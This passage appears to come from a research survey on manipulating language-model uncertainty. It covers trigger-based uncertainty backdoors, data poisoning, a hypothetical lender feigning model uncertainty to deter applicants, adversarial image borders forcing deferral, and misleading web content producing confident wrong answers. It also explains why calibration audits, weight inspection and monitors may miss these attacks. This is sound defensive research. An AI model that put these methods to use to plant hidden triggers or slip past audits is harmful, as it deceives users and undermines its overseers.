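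On a fifth set of questions, about summarizing documents, the short trigger string raised uncertainty in 97.2% of cases in Yi-34B and in every case in the other three models. Any increase counted as a success, so these rates don't measure how large the effect was. Accuracy was similar with and without the trigger.

The backdoor usually still worked when the prompt or subject changed, but it was less reliable in Mistral. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to 76.8% in Mistral and stayed at 100% in the other models. On medical exam questions, the rate in Mistral fell to 57.2%. Zeng and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and only tried to raise uncertainty, so their results don't show whether a trigger could make a model falsely confident.

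Ordinary tests may also miss other kinds of backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), models with backdoors scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poisoned data. The attacks' success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data rather than the share of the data they made up. The experiments did not test uncertainty.

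### Providers that feign uncertainty

A company may also have a reason to distort the confidence of the model it runs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about these applicants, then uses that uncertainty to send them through a long review that many will abandon. Regulators see few rejections, and the model's accuracy looks normal.

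Rabanser and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a classifier less confident about a chosen group while it still predicts the right class. Their targets included photographs of willow trees, white men's faces in an age-guessing task, and people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted home-improvement loans.

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
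|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 |
| Photographs | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |

Accuracy barely changed, while ECE at least doubled in every case. But this increase probably makes this kind of manipulation look easier to detect than it is. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise ECE by at most 0.02, yet ECE on the photographs rose by 0.116. Most of that increase must have come from something other than the willows, perhaps because the extra training also disturbed the model's confidence in other images. Without such side effects, ECE would hardly reveal the manipulation.

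These experiments used small classifiers, so they don't show how well the same method would work on a language model. But the loan example applies to any service that refuses or delays cases when its model's uncertainty is high.

### Inputs that flatten predictions

An attacker can also lower a model's confidence without access to the deployed system's weights or settings. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers questions about images and passes those it is unsure about to an expensive model. A user who prefers the expensive model has an incentive to make the cheap one seem unsure, at the provider's expense.

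The attack adds a patterned border to an image, which makes the low-compute model's predictions resemble its usual predictions at a temperature of 3 or 4. The same border worked on many images and left their contents visible, so the high-compute model could still answer. Designing the border required the output scores of the low-compute model or a related one, but not the system's confidence measure or threshold.

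On MMMU, a set of image questions, the border reduced the average probability of a small Gemma model's answer from 0.87 to 0.04, and that of a small Qwen model's answer from 0.73 to 0.09. It also reduced two other measures of confidence, one based on the probability of the whole response and the other on agreement between repeated responses.

Of the published attacks, this one is closest to a change in gain, because its target was a temperature-scaled copy of the original prediction. But the researchers measured only the output and did not test whether the border changed the normalization scale or altered the logits in some other way.

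*Chatter Attack* (2026) raises the entropy of a single reasoning model's output to keep it expressing self-doubt, so that it wastes computation before it finishes.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Other attacks change a model's answer but leave its confidence high. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that choose an action quickly and return a probability for each option: two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. The models answered arithmetic questions by clicking buttons on 1,440 simulated web pages. Li and colleagues then added a comment to each page that either stated a false answer or misinterpreted the numbers.

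The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.6% on the original pages to about 36% with either kind of comment. In Jev 1.13, false answers reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, while average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. Three-quarters of this model's errors on questions it had originally answered correctly had a confidence of at least 0.8, so a system that accepted every decision at or above that threshold would have accepted them.

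The damage varied between models. When comments misinterpreted the numbers, Luna Decisions became much less confident, and its ECE rose only to 11.8%. The misinterpretations raised Jev 1.14's ECE to 52.8%. Jev 1.14 resisted most of the false answers and had an ECE of 6.9% in that test.

A little reasoning helped the model resist misleading pages. On 48 sampled tasks with instructions to treat outside claims cautiously, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the misleading pages correctly. The general chat version of the same model answered 95.8% correctly after writing about 30 tokens of reasoning, but took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29. Reasoning explains only part of this improvement, because even without it the chat version chose the attacker's answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for Luna Decisions. Reasoning reduced the chat version's rate to 4.2%.

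Stated confidence can fail in a similar way. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a model that looks up building rules in a collection of documents. After the researchers added false documents, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Answers the model rated 5 out of 5 for confidence were correct 61.6% of the time, down from 91.4% before the attack. Its ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.489).

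Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make models state lower confidence. They made small changes to questions, such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept the changes that lowered confidence most. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, two of these methods lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 points. The methods had no effect on most questions, but confidence fell by about 18 points where they worked.

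Adding a sequence of optimized words to the system prompt sometimes had a larger effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's average confidence by up to 29.5 points. GPT-3.5's confidence dropped by an average of only 1.6 points across the tests.

Unlike a change in gain, these attacks often changed the answer. The two methods that altered the questions changed 22% and 42% of answers that had been correct. An accuracy test would therefore reveal the problem only if it included the altered questions.

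A drop in a model's confidence doesn't prove that it was attacked. According to *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), phrases in a model's own reasoning can shift its confidence. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" tended to raise it, and phrases about checking for mistakes to lower it.

### Are entropy neurons a likely target?

These experiments show that attackers can manipulate a model's uncertainty through either its training or its inputs. Entropy neurons or the normalization scale may be convenient targets, but this is an inference that no published experiment appears to have tested.

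The two closest studies examined attacks with goals other than changing a model's confidence. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) aims to steal training data and treats LayerNorm as an obstacle because its rescaling interferes with the backdoor. *QuantAttack* (2023) tries to make image models use more computing resources. The attack's success depended on the learned weights in the normalization layers, while attempts to lower the mean and variance of those layers' inputs did not help.

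In ablation experiments by Stolfo and colleagues, a few neurons could change a model's entropy while rarely changing its top answer. An accuracy test might therefore not detect an attack through those neurons.

Attackers also might not bother to target these neurons. Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning worked without any knowledge of them, and a dishonest provider could change the temperature instead. In some models, the neurons act mostly by changing particular logits, so an attack through them could change the model's answers and become easier to notice. Such an attack also might not affect the confidence a model states in words.

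Researchers could check whether the trigger in existing backdoored models enlarges the normalization scale, then hold the scale at its normal value and see whether the extra uncertainty disappears. If it did, the backdoor would be raising uncertainty through the normalization scale, as entropy neurons do, even though its designers had not aimed for that.

### Defences and their evidence

Calibration audits have the most direct evidence, though only for classifiers. In Rabanser and colleagues' method, an auditor supplies cases with known answers, groups them by the model's confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The gap in the targeted bin was 0.58 for the photographs, but only 0.11 for the loans and 0.09 for the incomes. Those smaller gaps would be harder to tell from ordinary miscalibration.

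A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove the result without revealing the model. The proof took less than a second per case for the loan and income models, but an estimated 333 seconds on a laptop for the face model. At that rate, 1,000 faces would take almost four days, and language models are usually much larger.

The audit can also miss a group that its test cases don't cover. Suppose a lender suppresses confidence for 200 of 10,000 applicants, so that the model is right about 95% of them but its confidence is only 0.6. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, its overall ECE is just 0.007, but testing those applicants separately would reveal a gap of 0.35. A backdoor is harder to find because the auditor would have to include the trigger in the test inputs. Refitting the temperature on held-out questions could undo a gain change that affected every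 input equally, but not one that appeared only with a trigger.

Comparing several measures of uncertainty is still only a proposed way to detect tampering. Liu and colleagues' attack lowered three measures together, so agreement between measures doesn't show that they are reliable. Obadinma and Zhu found that attacks widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, so an unusually large gap might be a useful warning. But the two often differ without an attack, and researchers would need to measure how many false alarms this caused.

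Researchers have tested whether checking a model's weights can reveal backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a method that labelled four of five known backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so only the "backdoored" label was informative. These were the models used to develop the method, so it may do worse on new ones. A backdoor that changes only a model's confidence might also leave different traces in the weights.

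Attempts to remove or block attacks have done little better. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Mistral model on 2,000 clean questions, but the trigger still worked every time. Removing out-of-place words from the prompt reduced its success rate only to 98%, and removing the 20% of weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. Obadinma and Zhu tested defenses against attacks on stated confidence. They found that rephrasing prompts often changed confidence even without an attack, and that filters missed most of the harmful prompts.

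Monitoring the normalization scale is also only a proposal. A monitor could learn the usual range of values for each type of input and flag values outside it, but stronger evidence about the next token can also enlarge the scale. The monitor would therefore need to measure how much of the final state lies in directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Even then, it would miss an attack that changed the logits directly.
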